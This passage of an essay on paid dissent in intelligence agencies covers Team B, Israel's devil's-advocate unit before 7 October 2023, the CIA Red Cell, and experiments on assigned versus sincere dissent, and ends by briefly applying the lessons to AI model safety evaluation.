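Two years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee approved of outside review in principle and found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively. But it criticized the choice of members for Pipes's group, who all came from one side of the debate, and concluded that this had predetermined the outcome. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to argue with prominent outsiders, and someone had leaked a one-sided account to the press.

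Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the arguments while refusing to say which side was right.

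Wallop was right that the estimates had for years underrated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, but later evidence helps to answer his objection. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it had about 235. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernization. The advisers thus seem to have chosen dissenters to correct underestimates when the agencies had already begun to overestimate.

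Opinion on Team B is still divided. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, criticizes hard-liners for rejecting what it presents as balanced professional judgments. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the panel's report and argues that some of the faults the panel identified still affect US assessments.

### Four warnings before 7 October 2023

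Israel set up a permanent department for dissent rather than a temporary panel. Military intelligence created this control department in 1974, after an official inquiry into the surprise attack, Al Majalla reports. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "on the contrary". According to the Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli think tank, it was meant to examine raw intelligence from a different perspective than that of the main Research Division.

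In September 2023 the prevailing view was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, warning that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. His reasons were Israel's move towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the recovery of Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority. He made the same case at meetings on 26 and 27 September. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

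The officer gave this account in a letter he wrote in December, after the attack. In the published extracts, he says he predicted a confrontation, not an invasion of Israeli towns. Outsiders can't tell how often the unit had given similar warnings before.

A unit whose job is to disagree will often be wrong, so how often it warns matters. Suppose a surprise attack comes in one of every 100 quarters. If the unit warns before 90% of attacks but also in half of the quarters without an attack, a warning raises the chance of an attack only from 1% to 1.8%, and officials have little reason to change their plans. If it warns before only half of attacks but in just 2% of the quarters without one, a warning raises the chance to 20%.

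The unit had also shrunk to two officers by October 2023, and they could challenge only the Research Division's assessments, according to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*. Some of the most specific warnings came from outside the unit. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed senior officers that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, quotes a lieutenant colonel as responding to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Dissent can therefore fail even when it is sincere, since nobody had assigned the sergeant to disagree.

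Dissenters also could not use evidence that nobody had collected. For years, Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately not monitored lower-ranking commanders, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Military intelligence had no agents of its own in Gaza.

All Israel News reports that in early 2025 military intelligence was expanding the control unit, giving it authority over every branch and raising the rank of its head to brigadier general. Decision-makers may listen more to a higher-ranking head, but his predecessor's notes had already reached them, so lack of access cannot have been the only problem.

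### The Red Cell and a law on alternative analysis

Colby also wanted a formal devil's advocate in the United States after the 1973 war. Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* that the agencies never put Colby's proposal into practice, but that its lessons helped lead to later efforts such as the CIA's Red Cell.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, created the Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its analysts write short papers to provoke thought, not to give the agency's official view. In one, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, they asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. A "what if" paper like this makes no prediction that could prove wrong. Most of the papers are secret, so outsiders can't judge how often they have changed a decision.

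After the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence, who must assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". That wording gives the agencies wide discretion. In practice, they trained analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for testing a conclusion.

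The director's office now has fewer people to enforce the requirement. President Trump has cut back the office along with other national security agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). It is not publicly clear how active the Red Cell still is.

Ten years after the law, agencies were not routinely measuring whether the techniques worked. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 review for the research organization RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts and read a small sample of reports. Six of 29 long CIA papers from July 2014 clearly used a structured technique. Many analysts said the techniques took too much time.

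The reviewers thought that papers using the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects where several outcomes were already plausible. The reviewers did not test whether those papers were more accurate. One CIA paper set a Team A against a Team B but did not indicate whether the two sides really disagreed or were arguing assigned positions.

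### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by Charlan Nemeth's group that tested whether that difference matters. People discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both conditions.

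When the participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly thought of ways to defend their original view. Assigned dissent may therefore leave a group more confident in a mistake. Artner and colleagues cite other academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes had this effect.

One possible reason is that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to reject the assigned position, and one known to hold it. Groups with the sincere dissenter found more and better solutions than any of the others. Even a devil's advocate who agreed with her own arguments was less useful when people knew she was playing a role.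 In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't argue with someone who is pretending.

These were short exercises with little at stake. An intelligence officer who spends two years as devil's advocate may come to believe some of what he argues, as the head of the Israeli unit apparently did in 2023.

### A structured technique that did not improve accuracy

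Agencies can also ask every analyst to challenge her own conclusion. In a widely taught technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, she lists the possible explanations and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each. She then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in favour.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this technique on 50 British analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use it, and let the other half work as they liked. The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man probably belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man (such as his languages and whether he had a job), and how common each trait was in each tribe.

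| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability if the analyst ignores tribe size | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The right answer was Conda. An analyst who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but forgot that few people are Acanda would have chosen Acanda. Only 12% of the analysts who used the technique took tribe size into account, compared with 52% of the others, probably because its instructions don't mention such information.

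The technique made little difference to the final answers. Among analysts who used it, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of those who didn't, and guessing would have produced 25%. With so few analysts, the margin of error on that difference is about 27 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Most of the trained analysts also departed from the instructions, and only five of 25 relied solely on evidence against each explanation, so the result applies to the technique as analysts use it after half a day's training.

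*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested a different remedy, using numerical probabilities from the same 50 analysts. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent and add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it would not have helped in 1973, when most analysts made the same mistake.

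### Why paid dissent fails and what might help

The cases suggest three ways paid dissent can fail. Officials can ignore it, as they did in Israel. It can become a routine that nobody takes seriously, and from Nemeth's experiments, the risk seems greater when people know the dissenter is playing a part. Those who appoint the dissenters can also use them to promote a conclusion they already hold, as Hart accused the advisers behind Team B of doing.

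Separate access to raw evidence would let dissenters see reports their colleagues left out. But two officers can't read everything a large agency collects, so access would help little without staff. A former head of the Israeli unit argues in The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* that strategic warnings should draw on all sources, because selected raw reports can mislead.

A direct line to decision-makers keeps a warning from being softened on its way up, but it does not oblige anyone to act. Agencies could at least make warnings harder to ignore by requiring the official responsible for the prevailing view to reply in writing and state what evidence would change his mind.

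Scored predictions could show whose dissent deserves attention. If the devil's advocate and the Research Division both recorded probabilities for events in the next three months, officials could later compare their accuracy. Surprise attacks are too rare for this, so most of the questions would have to concern smaller events, such as rocket fire or military exercises. A good record on those would distinguish an analyst from a colleague who predicts disaster every month, though it would not prove that she could foresee an invasion.

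To prevent capture, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended outside panels with a broad range of views. Moynihan warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will call it biased no matter who is on it. Scoring claims for accuracy would also help, at least for claims as specific as the number of Backfire bombers.

The three cases can't show how often paid dissent works, because the public usually hears about dissenters after a disaster, when investigators look for anyone who was right. A devil's advocate who prevents a mistake leaves no disaster to investigate, and people soon forget one who was wrong. Records that might correct this picture are often secret. To measure the value of dissenters, an agency would have to assign them to some subjects at random and compare the accuracy of its forecasts with and without them.

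### Dissenters who use the same sources

An AI company could similarly pay a team to argue that its model is unsafe, and promise that the team's pay and promotion will not depend on whether the model is released. This would solve the problem of pay. But Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* defines devil's advocacy as offering alternative perspectives "based upon the same inputs". A team with only the company's own test results could find mistakes in how colleagues interpreted them, but not dangers the tests did not cover. Evaluators inside AI companies have the same limitation unless they can run new tests.

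Having a second AI model argue against the first one's answers would cost less. That might expose weak reasoning, but AI models often share errors, and people may dismiss the objections because they know the model was told to object. If both models have learned the same false generalization about acid reducers and cancer drugs, the challenge will probably be weak. The Hannover staff avoided that mistake by looking up data on the particular drugs, so a paid dissenter needs a budget for finding evidence as well as a salary.
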